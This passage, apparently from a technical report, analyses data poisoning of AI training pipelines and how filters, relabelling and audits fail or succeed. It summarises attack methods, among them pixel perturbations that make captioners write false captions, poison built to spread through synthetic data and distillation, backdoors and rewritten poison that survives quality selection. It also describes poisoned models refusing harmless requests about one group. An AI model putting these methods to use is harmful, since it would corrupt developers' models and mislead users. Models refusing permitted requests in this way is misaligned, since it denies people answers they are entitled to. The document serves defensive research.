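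Kaspersky acknowledged that overcautious detection rules probably caused some of these verdicts. Its post doesn't show how many, because it leaves out the results for the ten files without a false detection. *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), a post on the rival company blog WeLiveSecurity, added that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files. The experiment therefore shows that a false verdict can spread, but not that every company routinely copied verdicts.

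In 2015, Reuters reported allegations that Kaspersky had doctored ordinary files to look malicious and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal so that competitors would flag the harmless originals. Kaspersky denied the allegations and said it had itself been a victim in 2012, when an unknown party tricked it into flagging files from the Steam gaming platform and two internet companies.

Products can also agree because they share software. *MalDICT* (2023), a collection of malware datasets, identifies 11 products that use the BitDefender detection engine to varying degrees. If each verdict had a likelihood ratio of 4, treating the 11 as independent would give a combined ratio of more than four million. Many of the products add their own detection technology, so the true combined ratio lies between 4 and that figure.

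In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues tracked the daily verdicts of 65 products on 14,423 files for more than a year. They found groups of products whose verdicts were too strongly correlated to count as independent. Products often changed a verdict soon after another product had made the same change. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) summarises this as widespread copying, although two companies that learn about a file from the same source would also change their verdicts close together.

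Of the 115 academic papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed, 50 counted a file as malicious if a single antivirus product flagged it. Under that rule, an attacker has to fool only one product to get a harmless file labeled malicious. Requiring more products to agree helps only if their verdicts are independent. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that combines antivirus verdicts, therefore counts matching output from related products as one vote, but it can do this only for relationships that its developers know about.

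### How labels can expose manipulation

Relabelling by independent people can also reveal manipulated data when the original label is false and the relabellers can recognise the truth, so it does not catch a clean-label attack. The relabellers also have to work without seeing the first label. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels text by the characteristics of its speaker, reveals a language model's answers only after the annotators have recorded their own. The model's answers still helped people notice details they had missed.

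Relabelling a random sample is a weak test for a small attack. If an attacker has falsified 250 of 100,000 labels and a developer relabels 1,000 at random, the sample has a 92% chance of containing at least one falsified label, but on average it contains only two or three. If honest annotators make mistakes 5% of the time, the sample also contains about 50 ordinary errors, with nothing to distinguish them from the falsified labels.

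The attack is easier to see when labels are grouped by topic or by annotator. Suppose the 250 false labels all concern one product that appears in 500 items. Relabelling 100 of those items would turn up about 50 false labels, compared with about five from ordinary mistakes.

Hidden test items, whose answers the developer knows, expose annotators who are careless or who lie about everything. An annotator who lies only about one brand will pass unless the test covers that brand. Test items can also miss the influence of suggested labels. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, people failed 11.6% of the check questions, and seeing suggestions made no significant difference to the failure rate. The checks used clear-cut quotes, which annotators could get right while still following GPT-4 on harder quotes. An item with a deliberately wrong suggestion would test for that influence directly. To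 test the whole review process, Ivezic similarly recommends that developers plant some reversed labels and see whether reviewers find them.

Disagreement between labellers is most informative when an item has one correct answer and the labellers worked separately. Cisco compares its automatic labels with human ones for this reason, and treats a growing gap as a sign that the automatic labeller has gone wrong or that attacks have changed. Disagreement means little on matters of opinion, because honest people often disagree about them.

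Copying removes disagreement over time, so the order of the verdicts is worth keeping. Someone who checked one of Kaspersky's harmless files at the start would have seen a single detection that deserved a closer look. Ten days later, the same file could have had up to 15 matching verdicts. Of the 115 papers Zhu and colleagues surveyed, 104 used a single snapshot, which cannot show who flagged a file first.

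User feedback is the hardest case, because each person rates a private conversation and nobody else judges the same response. A developer can get a second opinion by sending some rated responses to independent reviewers. To catch the coin-flip attack, the reviewers would need to judge whether the reply about wags is true. If they judged only whether the model followed instructions, they would approve the reply, because the model did what the prompt asked.

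## How enrichment makes manipulated data look better

A field added to an item during enrichment is evidence about the item only if it depends on something outside the item, such as an independent record that confirms a date. Fluent prose, a high quality score and a caption that a model wrote from the picture all depend on the item alone, so they make it look better documented without giving anyone more reason to believe it.

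### A doctored photograph

Suppose someone pastes a Japanese beetle, an invasive pest, into a photograph of a vineyard in Burgundy and posts the result on the gardening site. A model in the pipeline captions it "Japanese beetle feeding on a vine leaf", recognises the church in the background and adds the name of the village. Both additions describe the picture accurately, and anyone who searches the dataset finds what looks like a documented sighting of the pest in a named place.

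| Added field | What it depends on | What it reveals about the sighting |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | The picture | Nothing, since a real beetle would get the same caption |
| Village name | The church in the picture | Where the background is, but not whether the beetle was there |
| Image quality score | The picture | Nothing |
| Date from the file | A field that the uploader can edit | Little, unless another source confirms it |
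| Older copy without the beetle | Another website | Strong evidence of doctoring |
| Inspectors' trap records | A separate observation | Whether the pest was in the area, but not whether the photograph is real |

The caption has a likelihood ratio of 1, on the same measure used for labels, so it doesn't change the odds that the sighting is real, however confident the model's wording is.

Models can also get such details wrong. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes a test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots ten press photographs and asked who took each one, where and when. Only 14 of 280 answers got all three right. Grok said a photograph of a flood in Valencia showed Venice, partly because someone in it wore a "Venice Beach" shirt. Copilot said a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar was taken by a "John Smith" at a cathedral in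 Moscow. It cited file metadata, reverse image searches and copyright records, but the screenshot it had received contained no metadata.

GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter of its answers fully correct. CJR attributes this partly to the model sometimes searching for the image itself and returning links to pages that contained it. Those links were evidence because anyone could open them and compare the pictures. Copilot's report described the same kind of search but included nothing to check. A pipeline that uses a model for such lookups should therefore store the matching page, not just the model's statement that it found one.

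All ten photographs were genuine, so the test could not show whether the chatbots would accept a fake. In a case reported by RNZ (2025), Gemini and Copilot both identified an AI-generated picture of a protest as real, although the news agency AFP found that Gemini had generated it. Newer models may be better at both locating photographs and detecting fakes, but even a correct village name would not show that there was a beetle in the vineyard.

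### Style and quality scores

Quality classifiers respond to a text's style as well as its content. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 randomly chosen web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation. They scored both versions of each document with three classifiers that rate educational value, typically from 0 to 5.

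| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rejections reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column covers documents that originally scored 2 or lower but passed a threshold of 3 after rewriting. Most documents still failed, as the low averages suggest. FineWeb-Edu's average rose least, but about 1% of the rewritten documents still passed at a stricter threshold of 4. Its average also rose in each of the 26 subject areas the researchers examined.

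Part of the problem is the classifiers' training labels, which come from a large language model. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to rate 100 web pages by the labelling model's criteria, with three students rating each page. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked pages whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

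The study tested style and did not involve live attacks. A clearer version of a page may deserve a higher quality score, but it is a mistake to treat that score as a sign that the page is true. An attacker can exploit this mistake by making a false text clearer before posting it. A pipeline that paraphrases pages may do this for the attacker, since a paraphrase usually keeps a page's claims.

Deliberately wrong text already scores well on quality classifiers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports a manual check of 158 texts from Poison Fountain, which found errors in 69.6% of them. The FineWeb-Edu classifier gave Poison Fountain's text a score of 1.21, compared with 1.14 for ordinary text from the FineWeb corpus. The classifier from the DCLM pipeline put 42.6% of the poisoned text above its threshold, but only 11.2% of real English pages from a raw crawl. A likely reason is that most of the poisoned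 text reads like technical documentation, which resembles the educational material that the FineWeb-Edu classifier scores highly. Even so, the full DCLM pipeline removed almost all of the poisoned text.

Poison Fountain also produces computer code, and the researchers measured how well passing a filter indicates that a code sample is sound. Of the samples they checked, 66.5% were defective, compared with 65.2% of those that passed the filters of StarCoder2, a pipeline for code. Passing multiplied the odds that a sample was sound by only about 1.06, so it provided almost no information.

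A developer could ask a language model to score accuracy directly. When the researchers gave six models the same instructions as their human annotators, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.92.

Quality scores do catch poisoned text that reads badly. *Winter Soldier* (2025) used crafted training text to plant a harmless secret behaviour, so that a dataset's owner could tell whether someone had trained on it. A quality classifier rated every crafted text as low quality. The researchers had not tried to disguise the texts, so the result is little evidence of whether quality scores would catch an attacker who writes well.

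### Selection as amplification

A pipeline that keeps only the best-scoring items changes the proportions of what remains:

*share after selection = share before × (pass rate of the item ÷ pass rate of all items)*

If the pipeline keeps the top 5% of documents and one kind of document always ranks in that 5%, its pass rate is 100% and its share of the data grows by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20.

*GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) examined this with leaked test questions, which developers want to keep out of training data because a model that has seen them gets an inflated score. The researchers hid 35 questions with their answers among 99,965 web documents and ranked all 100,000 with four classifiers. The DCLM classifier placed all 25 questions from two of the three tests in its top 5%. Keeping only those 5,000 documents would raise these questions' share of the data from 0.025%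 to 0.5%. The researchers calculated this 20-fold increase from the rankings and did not measure it in a training run.

The DCLM classifier learned to recognise good text from instructions with answers and from a forum where people explain things simply. A test question with a worked solution resembles both. Godey and colleagues trained their own classifier on a broader set of criteria, including accuracy, clarity and grammar, and it did not noticeably favour test questions. How much a classifier amplifies such text therefore depends on its training examples, which an attacker can study when they are public.

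OLMo's developers used the DCLM classifier for the second generation of models but not the first. Godey and colleagues found exact copies of 24% of one test's questions in the second generation's training data, compared with 1% in the training data for the first. The classifier may explain part of this rise, but other differences between the two datasets could also have contributed.

An attacker who owns a website can write whole pages in a format that the classifier favours. If the attacker comments on someone else's page, the score depends mostly on the article above the comment. Some classifiers may not process the comment at all. The classifier in *GAPERON* processes only the first 512 tokens of each document, so text at the bottom of a longer page doesn't affect the score but still enters the corpus with the rest of the page.

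Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents, not their share. Selection does not make new copies of a document, so if a developer filters a fixed collection that contains 250 poisoned documents and all of them pass, the model still trains on 250. But a developer who needs a training set of a certain size has to start with 20 times as much text, and will collect about 20 times as many poisoned documents if they are equally common throughout the raw text.

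Some pipelines also amplify text that appears in many places. Godey and colleagues took their English web data from a collection whose curators had removed near-duplicates, then gave each remaining document extra weight based on how many copies there had been. This method treats repetition as a sign of value, much as a majority vote treats copied antivirus verdicts as agreement. In principle, someone could get the same extra weight for an article by posting it on hundreds of sites.

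Amplification figures also depend on which documents the poisoned text is compared with. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that 8.7% of documents from a raw crawl passed the FineWeb pipeline and 15.3% passed the C4 pipeline. Poison Fountain's text passed both more often, so its share of the data would grow by half in FineWeb and more than triple in C4. Both pipelines require English text, which made up only 28.1% of the raw crawl, and most of the apparent gain came from discarding documents in other languages.

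### Captions that depend on the picture

Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions. Developers used to take the captions from web pages, but many now generate new ones with a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the documentation of 13 image generators. For three, the documentation included nothing about captions. Among the other ten, every model since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023 had learned from machine-written captions.

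New captions stop the simplest attack. If someone uploads a picture of a statue with the caption "cat", the captioning model replaces the word with "statue". But the new caption depends on the picture, which the attacker also controls. Wu and colleagues exploited this in three steps:

1. They chose an ordinary picture, such as a statue, and a second picture of what they wanted the caption to describe, such as a cat.
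2. They made tiny changes to the pixels of the statue picture until the captioning model's internal representation of it was close to that of the cat. To a person, it still looked like a statue.
3. The captioning model then described a cat, and the pipeline stored the false caption with the picture.

The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on each of the three open captioning models tested. Image generators trained on the mislabelled pictures then produced the wrong subject in 94% to 99% of cases, such as sunflowers when asked for a cow. The mislabelled pictures were also more effective than ordinary pictures with false captions.

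This version of the attack requires a copy of the captioning model. Attackers can often get one easily, because most of the documented generators released after DALL-E 3 used public captioning models. Simple changes to the images before captioning disrupted most of the attacks until the researchers adapted the attacks. A stronger method of cleaning the images worked better but made the captions worse.

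### Training on a poisoned model's answers

Developers also use one model to write training data for another. This synthetic data is usually fluent and consistently formatted, and it comes from a model the developer already trusts. A poisoned model could therefore pass on manipulated data without any trace of the person who planted it.

By default, little poison passes from a poisoned model into the data it generates. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, poisoned language models and had them answer questions from public training sets. Even when the attack worked well on the poisoned model, the poison rarely appeared in the answers, because the questions seldom touched the poisoned subjects. When the researchers searched three large question sets for such subjects, they found matches for no more than 0.24% of the questions. Planting more poison does not help,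 because the attacker cannot control what the next developer asks.

Liang and colleagues then designed poison that would spread into synthetic data. They hid the planted text inside normal answers to unrelated questions, for example after phrases that occur often in training data. The poisoned model learned to insert the text when answering almost any question. The researchers had poisoned only 2% of the original examples, but in most versions of the experiment the text appeared in a far larger share of the synthetic data. Hiding the text this way often weakened the attack on the first model, although mixing in the original kind of poison mostly restored it. The planted text could also look out of place, so in some versions a language model wrote linking phrases around it.

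Distillation is a related practice in which a small "student" model learns from the answers of a larger "teacher". Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, imagine a contractor who helps write the teacher's training examples and slips in recommendations for a fictitious shop called Gibble. The teacher had 9 billion parameters and trained on 10,000 examples. A broad attack planted 50 of these examples to try to spread the advertising to as many tasks as possible. A narrow attack planted 25 and targeted only summaries of product reviews. The student had 2 billion parameters and trained on 5,000 of the teacher's answers. The table shows how often each model's answers contained the advertising.

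| Test | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Broad attack, tasks in the student's training | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| Broad attack, tasks new to both models | 5.6% | 33.4% |
| Narrow attack, target task | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| Narrow attack, other tasks | 0% | 0% |

The student was clearly worse than the teacher only on new tasks, where the advertising appeared six times as often. On the narrow attack's target, the figure rose from 69.4% to 76.9%, but the error ranges overlap. Both poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on a sample of general knowledge questions, so an ordinary test of ability would not have revealed the problem.

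The advertising may have spread because the student saw many more examples of it than the teacher did. The teacher saw 50 planted examples. If it added the advertising to 69.2% of the 5,000 answers it wrote for the student, the student saw about 3,500. Anyone reviewing the student's training data would find thousands of fluent recommendations from a capable model and no sign of the contractor.

The two studies appear to conflict because they make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Chaudhari and colleagues let the attacker draw the planted questions from the same kinds of task that the student's developer would later use. In Liang and colleagues' first experiment, the attacker did not know what kinds of task those would be. How far ordinary poison spreads through synthetic data therefore depends largely on whether an attacker can predict what the next developer will ask the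 model. This prediction is easier for a system with one narrow purpose than for a general assistant.

### What enrichment offers defenders

Reviewers can also compare each added field with the others. A caption derived from the beetle photograph cannot confirm the sighting, but it can expose a contradiction. If the caption mentions a vine in full leaf and the file is dated January, something is wrong with the picture or the date. A contradiction is usually more informative than agreement, because a careful attacker can make the fields agree.

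Checks of this kind suit real photographs attached to the wrong event. Software that compares only content will match a picture of one flood with an article about another. The News Media Provenance Dataset (2025) contains news articles with images whose places and dates of origin are recorded. Its creators, including Matyas Bohacek of Stanford University, tested whether six language models could judge if an image's place and date of origin fitted the article. The results were promising for places but weaker for dates.

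A model's guess at a location is less reliable than a recorded location, but it can still give an investigator a lead. In tests by the research group Bellingcat, published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, even the best models sometimes named the wrong place with confidence. A pipeline that stores such guesses should mark them as guesses, so that later stages don't treat them as recorded locations.

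These comparisons are possible only if the pipeline keeps the original, whether a check runs before or after enrichment. A new caption often replaces the one from the website, and a paraphrase can replace the page. Godey and colleagues instead attached added metadata to each document, which took more disk space but meant they didn't have to recompute the metadata each time they tried a new filter. This would also let a reviewer compare the added fields with the original text.

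In the attack on captions, a stored website caption of "statue" would contradict the machine's "cat". But captions on the web are often poor, so checking for mismatches would also flag many unmanipulated pictures. The attacker may also control the website caption and can change it to "cat" so that the two agree. A second captioning model would be a more independent check, though an attacker may be able to fool it too. Wu and colleagues adapted their pictures to fool commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft whose workings they could not inspect, and succeeded more than 73% of the time.

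## Filtering data before training

Before a training run begins, a developer can stop an attack by deleting the manipulated items. The case for filtering at this point depends on three assumptions: removal is easier before training than after it, the manipulation is visible in the data, and discarding clean items by mistake does little harm.

Manipulated documents are easier to deal with before training, because deleting one afterwards does not change the model. But they can be harder to find at that stage, because the developer does not know what behaviour the attacker wanted, so a filter has to cover every possibility. If the model misbehaves after training, the developer can search for documents related to that behaviour.

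Filters also differ in how much computation they need. Software can count the words in a huge corpus with little computation. A language model would have to process 840 billion tokens to judge a billion documents of about 840 tokens each, the rough average in Dolma 3. Some filters need a model that has already trained on the suspect data, which loses much of the computation saved by filtering before training.

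Whether manipulation is visible depends partly on what each filter measures.

### What the main filters measure

Most filters give each item a score and remove the items on the wrong side of a cut-off.

The simplest filters are hand-written rules, such as a list of banned strings, but the developer has to know the strings in advance. Word counts avoid this problem. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested a version that compares the suspect dataset with a reference dataset:

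*ratio for a word = its frequency in the suspect dataset ÷ its frequency in the reference dataset*

The filter removes every item that contains a word with a ratio above the cut-off. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero when a word is missing from the reference dataset. The researchers chose the cut-off so the filter would flag at most 5% of a separate clean dataset. A rare trigger string has a very high ratio because clean text almost never contains it. An attack that uses ordinary words at ordinary rates barely changes the ratios.

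Perplexity filters remove text to which a language model assigns a low probability. They are useful against poisoned text made of random characters or disconnected words. They miss false statements written in fluent prose, and may remove legitimate but unusual text, such as a parts list or a poem.

Other filters look for outliers among embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item, and similar items have similar numbers. Activation clustering splits the embeddings of items that share a label into two groups and flags a group that is unusually small or distinct. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most and removes the items that lie farthest along it. This method depends on poisoned items sharing a feature that clean items lack, and on that feature accounting for much of the variation.

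Both methods originally used the internal activations of a model trained on the suspect data, so the developer had to train twice. A ready-made embedding model avoids the extra training run, but its embeddings may reflect an item's topic rather than the feature that makes the attack work.

High-loss removal discards the training examples that a model predicts worst, as measured by their loss. An example with a false label tends to have a high loss because its label conflicts with those of similar, correctly labelled examples. A clean-label poisoned example has a correct label, so it can have a low loss. Rare but legitimate examples and accidental labelling mistakes can also have high losses. The filter works less well if loss is measured late in training, because a model that trains for long enough learns the poisoned examples and their loss falls.

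A language model can also act as a judge. In the basic version that Draganov and colleagues tested, the judge reads up to 1,000 random items, describes any suspicious themes, and then checks every item against that description. Such a judge can respond to meaning as well as to individual words, but it can only flag an item if something in it seems suspicious.

A developer who has examples of an attack can train a detector on them. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes such a detector for images. A ready-made model turns each image into an embedding, and a conventional classifier learns to separate poisoned embeddings from clean ones. Gupta and Passerone evaluated the design on 176,200 images and three kinds of attack. They plan to handle new attacks by adding detectors, so someone has to discover each attack before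 a detector can be trained for it.

### When almost every flagged document is clean

A larger corpus makes it harder to find poisoned documents among the false alarms. If 250 of 1 billion documents are poisoned, a filter with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate misses 25 poisoned documents, as it would if the corpus were smaller, but it also flags about 10 million clean ones.

This is a good result if the developer deletes everything the filter flags. The corpus shrinks by 1%, and the 25 poisoned documents that remain are too few to create the simple backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested.

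The same result is nearly useless to a developer who wants to find out who is attacking and why, because only one flagged document in about 44,000 is poisoned. Reading all the flagged documents at one a minute would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work, so automatic removal can stop an attack without anyone learning that it happened. For one flagged document in ten to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0002%, or two clean documents in a million.

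An attacker who plants more documents changes both results. The table keeps the same corpus size and filter.

| Poisoned documents planted | Flagged | Get through | Flagged documents per poisoned one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 225 | 25 | 44,000 |
| 2,500 | 2,250 | 250 | 4,400 |
| 25,000 | 22,500 | 2,500 | 450 |

If an attacker plants 2,500 documents, enough survive automatic removal to create a simple backdoor. Manual investigation becomes ten times easier than with 250 documents, but it is still a great deal of work. The attacker would also need about 1.9 million attempts to get 2,500 documents into the corpus, compared with 190,000 for 250, at the 0.13% success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for a planted comment.

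These figures no longer hold if the attacker can test documents against the filter before planting them.

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, so reviewers have fewer flagged examples to check. In a dataset of 5,140 examples, 100 of them poisoned, the same filter would flag 90 poisoned examples and about 50 clean ones, which one person could read in an afternoon. The difficulty is building a filter that detects 90% of the poisoned examples.

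### Poison that filters catch

Filters can catch every poisoned item when the poison contains something conspicuous. Draganov and colleagues tested their filters on a standard research dataset in which a made-up word serves as the trigger. The word-count filter and the language model judge both caught all the poisoned items. The word-count filter flagged no clean items, while the judge flagged 6%. The judge's false positives lacked the trigger but contained other bad behaviour, so a developer might have wanted to remove them anyway.

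They also tried less conspicuous datasets and gave the filters inside information about the attack. Both filters caught every example in a dataset that uses facts about Hitler to give a model his persona. The word-count filter caught none of a dataset about Israeli dishes, while the judge caught all of it.

In another test, a GPT-5 judge had the key to a code that hid information in ordinary-looking answers. It caught all 1,035 coded examples in each of two datasets and flagged none of the 1,035 clean ones. However, the clean examples were plain multiple-choice questions, which made the test easier because the judge could have told them apart by format alone.

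In *Winter Soldier*, a quality classifier from NemoCurator, Nvidia's data-filtering software, rejected every poisoned text. The researchers had not disguised the texts, which were mostly disconnected words and fragments. The texts' perplexity, measured with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged 8.6, and the researchers concluded that a perplexity filter would work as well. But they gave no results for clean text in either test, so the classifier may also reject a large share of clean documents, and the 8.6 average is hard to interpret.

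### Poison that resembles ordinary training data

Poisoned examples do not visibly stand out when they are of a kind the developer wants in the dataset. Safety training, for instance, teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so its data contains many polite refusals. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) used refusals as the poison. The poisoned models learned to refuse harmless requests about a chosen group, such as men or the Democratic Party, while answering other requests normally.

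A filter for harmful content would miss poisoned examples that teach a model to refuse requests, because refusals contain nothing harmful. Llama 3.1 8B refused about 72% of the targeted requests when 2% of its fine-tuning data was poisoned. In another experiment, poisoning 1% of the data was enough to make a medical chatbot refuse healthcare questions from patients of one ethnicity.

Al Mamun and colleagues tested defences that examine a model's internal state, its updates or its outputs, and these failed to stop the attack. Those defences do not filter training data, so the results do not show whether a filter could have caught the refusals. A developer who counted refusals by subject might notice that an unusual number concerned one group, even though each refusal looked normal.

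In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested data filters against an attacker who wants a model trained on user-submitted examples to reveal what other users submitted. With 50 poisoned examples in the training data, the share of other users' questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word from one model rose from 2.38% to 8.84%. The poisoned examples were normal questions and answers on the right subject.

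In one experiment, researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones about mathematics. They ran each of three anomaly detectors on the instructions alone, the responses alone, and both together, and set each to flag 2% of the examples. They also tested a language model judge, for a total of ten configurations. Five of the ten caught none of the poisoned examples.

F1 combines a filter's detection rate with its precision, the share of flagged items that are poisoned. A perfect filter scores 1. The best configuration scored 0.378, with a detection rate of 38.8% and a precision of 36.9%. The judge scored 0.024. Only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, which is no better than picking at random.

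Automatically removing the examples flagged by the best filter would not have stopped the attack, because about 60 of the 100 poisoned examples would have remained, and 50 were enough for the attack to work. The filter would have been much more useful for selecting examples for human review. It flagged about 100 examples, more than a third of them poisoned, so a reviewer would have had little to read. But the reviewer would have had to recognise poisoned examples that looked normal, and Furukawa and Oprea did not test whether reviewers could do this. A developer would also not have known in advance which of the ten configurations to trust.

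### How strict selection can help an attacker

Discarding clean items does little harm when plenty of similar ones remain, as is often the case in a web corpus. However, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that large models can do better without filtering. In fine-tuning, clean examples also dilute the poisoned ones, so discarding clean examples can make an attack stronger.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, studied the practice of keeping only the best-scoring part of a fine-tuning dataset. They mixed 100 poisoned examples, meant to weaken a model's safety training, with 1,900 clean ones. They then scored all 2,000 with a quality scorer called DataMan and removed the lowest-scoring 10% to 90%. The table shows how much of the poisoned and clean data remained in the tests with Llama 2.

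| Poisoned examples | 10% of dataset removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 30% | 6% | 0% |
| Harmless-looking | 95–98% | 83–88% | 32–39% |
| Rewritten to score well | 100% | 100% | 91% |

Quality selection worked well against openly harmful examples, most of which had low scores. It removed few of the harmless-looking poisoned examples until it had also removed most of the clean data. Almost all of the examples rewritten to score well survived. They also survived two other quality scorers at higher rates than the other kinds of poison, although the researchers had optimised them only for DataMan.

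If the strictest setting kept exactly 200 examples, 91 of them were poisoned. The poisoned share would then have risen from 5% to about 46%, because selection removed a much larger share of the clean examples than of the poisoned ones.

To measure the damage, the researchers sent each fine-tuned model 330 harmful requests and had another model rate the responses from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table shows the average ratings for clean data and for data with the rewritten poison.

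| Model | Clean, nothing removed | Poisoned, nothing removed | Clean, 90% removed | Poisoned, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.25 | 2.55 | 1.65 | 3.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.74 | 3.94 | 1.73 | 4.01 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 2.20 | 3.42 | 1.69 | 3.43 |

Without selection, the poison added only 0.30 to Llama 2's rating, which clean fine-tuning had already raised from 1.13 to 2.25. After strict selection, the gap between its poisoned and clean ratings was 1.65. The poisoned ratings of the other two models hardly changed, but their clean ratings fell, so their gaps widened too.

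Selection can also concentrate poison that nobody has optimised to survive it. Using a different selection method, Li and colleagues found that the harmful share of one dataset could rise as filtering became stricter. In a separate test, they varied the amount of clean data from 900 to 2,900 examples, both without selection and with selection removing 90% of the dataset. More clean data made the model less harmful, although the benefit levelled off.

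### Phantom Transfer

In a study first published in February 2026 and later revised, Draganov and colleagues tested whether filtering can stop an attack when the developer knows exactly how it works. Their poisoned datasets consisted of short answers to everyday instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of about 52,000 instructions. One answer defines an API as "A software intermediary." Each dataset made models favour one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The answers never openly referred to the target, and the datasets appeared to teach only brevity.

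The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. They then asked each model 50 variations of a question such as "Name your favourite religion" and counted how often it named the target. The models named it well under 1% of the time after training on clean data, and 51% of the time on average after training on poisoned answers that Gemma 3 had written.

Earlier research on "subliminal learning" showed that a model can acquire a preference from unrelated text written by another model, but the effect almost disappeared when the two models came from different families. In this study, GPT-4.1 acquired preferences from Gemma's answers, and three other models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families were also vulnerable, to varying degrees.

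None of the filters with a reported detection rate caught more than 5.8% of the poisoned items. The word-count filter flagged 4.1% to 5.4% of them, often because of details such as code formatting, and 3.6% of clean items. The basic language model judge flagged 0.1% to 1.2% of poisoned items and 7.8% of clean items, so neither filter was separating poisoned items from clean ones.

A better-informed judge, GPT-5.1-mini, flagged 1.4% to 5.8%. It had a full description of the attack, the target's name and a list of signs to watch for. In the UK dataset, it flagged an answer that gave tea and rain as examples of liquids and another that contained the British spelling "optimisation".

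The researchers then fine-tuned the four models on the data that remained after each defence. Every figure in the table is an average over 16 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of original model and target.

| Defence | Answers that named the target |
|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% of items, for comparison | 55.7% |
| Word counts | 51.6% |
| Word counts, with a clean version of the dataset as reference | 52.8% |
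| Language model judge | 53.3% |
| Judge with a description of the attack | 47.7% |
| Paraphrase of every answer | 35.9% |

Paraphrasing helped most, but even after GPT-5.1-mini reworded every answer in the dataset, the models still named the target more than a third of the time. The rate ranged from 8% in two of the Stalin tests to 70% in one of the Reagan tests. In one case, GPT-4.1 Mini named the UK more often after paraphrasing than after random removal. The researchers ran each combination only once, so small differences between defences may be noise. Graf and colleagues had found that paraphrasing destroys most trigger strings, but this attack didn't use one.

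Five other defences, tested only on GPT-4.1 Mini, did little better. Four of them, including activation clustering and spectral signatures, searched for outliers among embeddings. After these filters, the model still named the target in 30% to 82% of its answers.

The fifth defence was a classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same four attacks, an advantage no real developer would have. It sorted items into five classes, one clean and four poisoned, and was right only 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It stopped the Stalin attack completely, but rates for the other targets remained at 34% to 56%. It also left far fewer items to train on, which may explain part of the improvement.

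Inspecting items one at a time misses a signal made up of slight tendencies across many items that each look ordinary. Draganov and colleagues suspect that models learn during pretraining which small choices of wording go with which subjects, but they have not identified the choices that carry the preference. They saw nothing suspicious in the samples, but did not formally test whether human reviewers could find a pattern.

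The attack requires much more control than someone who can only post comments would have. In the main experiments, every item was poisoned. In a separate test, the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned items, not their number. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean items worked about as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for their backdoors. Because the share matters for this attack, a developer can weaken it by adding clean data, but needs a large supply from a source the attacker has not reached.

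An attacker also cannot count on success with every target. The researchers tried 30 public figures as targets on three sizes of Gemma 3. The largest model named the target more often by at least 10 percentage points for only 11 of the 30.

### Auditing the Phantom Transfer models

The filters that the researchers tried had failed on the datasets for two kinds of model. One kind always favoured Reagan, and the other had a backdoor that made it favour Catholicism when the prompt mentioned Reagan. The researchers therefore checked whether an audit could find the problem in the finished models.

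The simplest audit was the most successful. The researchers asked each model four direct questions, such as what its favourite thing was and where its loyalty lay. A GPT-5 judge then assessed from the answers whether "something is off". The table shows how often it flagged a problem.

| Model | Always favours Reagan | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% |
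| Gemma 3 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Unpoisoned Gemma 3, for comparison | 30% | 10% |

The judge raised an alarm every time for the models that always favoured Reagan, but also 30% of the time for a clean model. At those rates, an alarm multiplies the odds of poisoning by only about 3.3. If one model in a hundred were poisoned, about 97% of alarms would be false. The false alarm rate also comes from a single clean model, a Gemma 3, and clean versions of the other three models might have had different rates.

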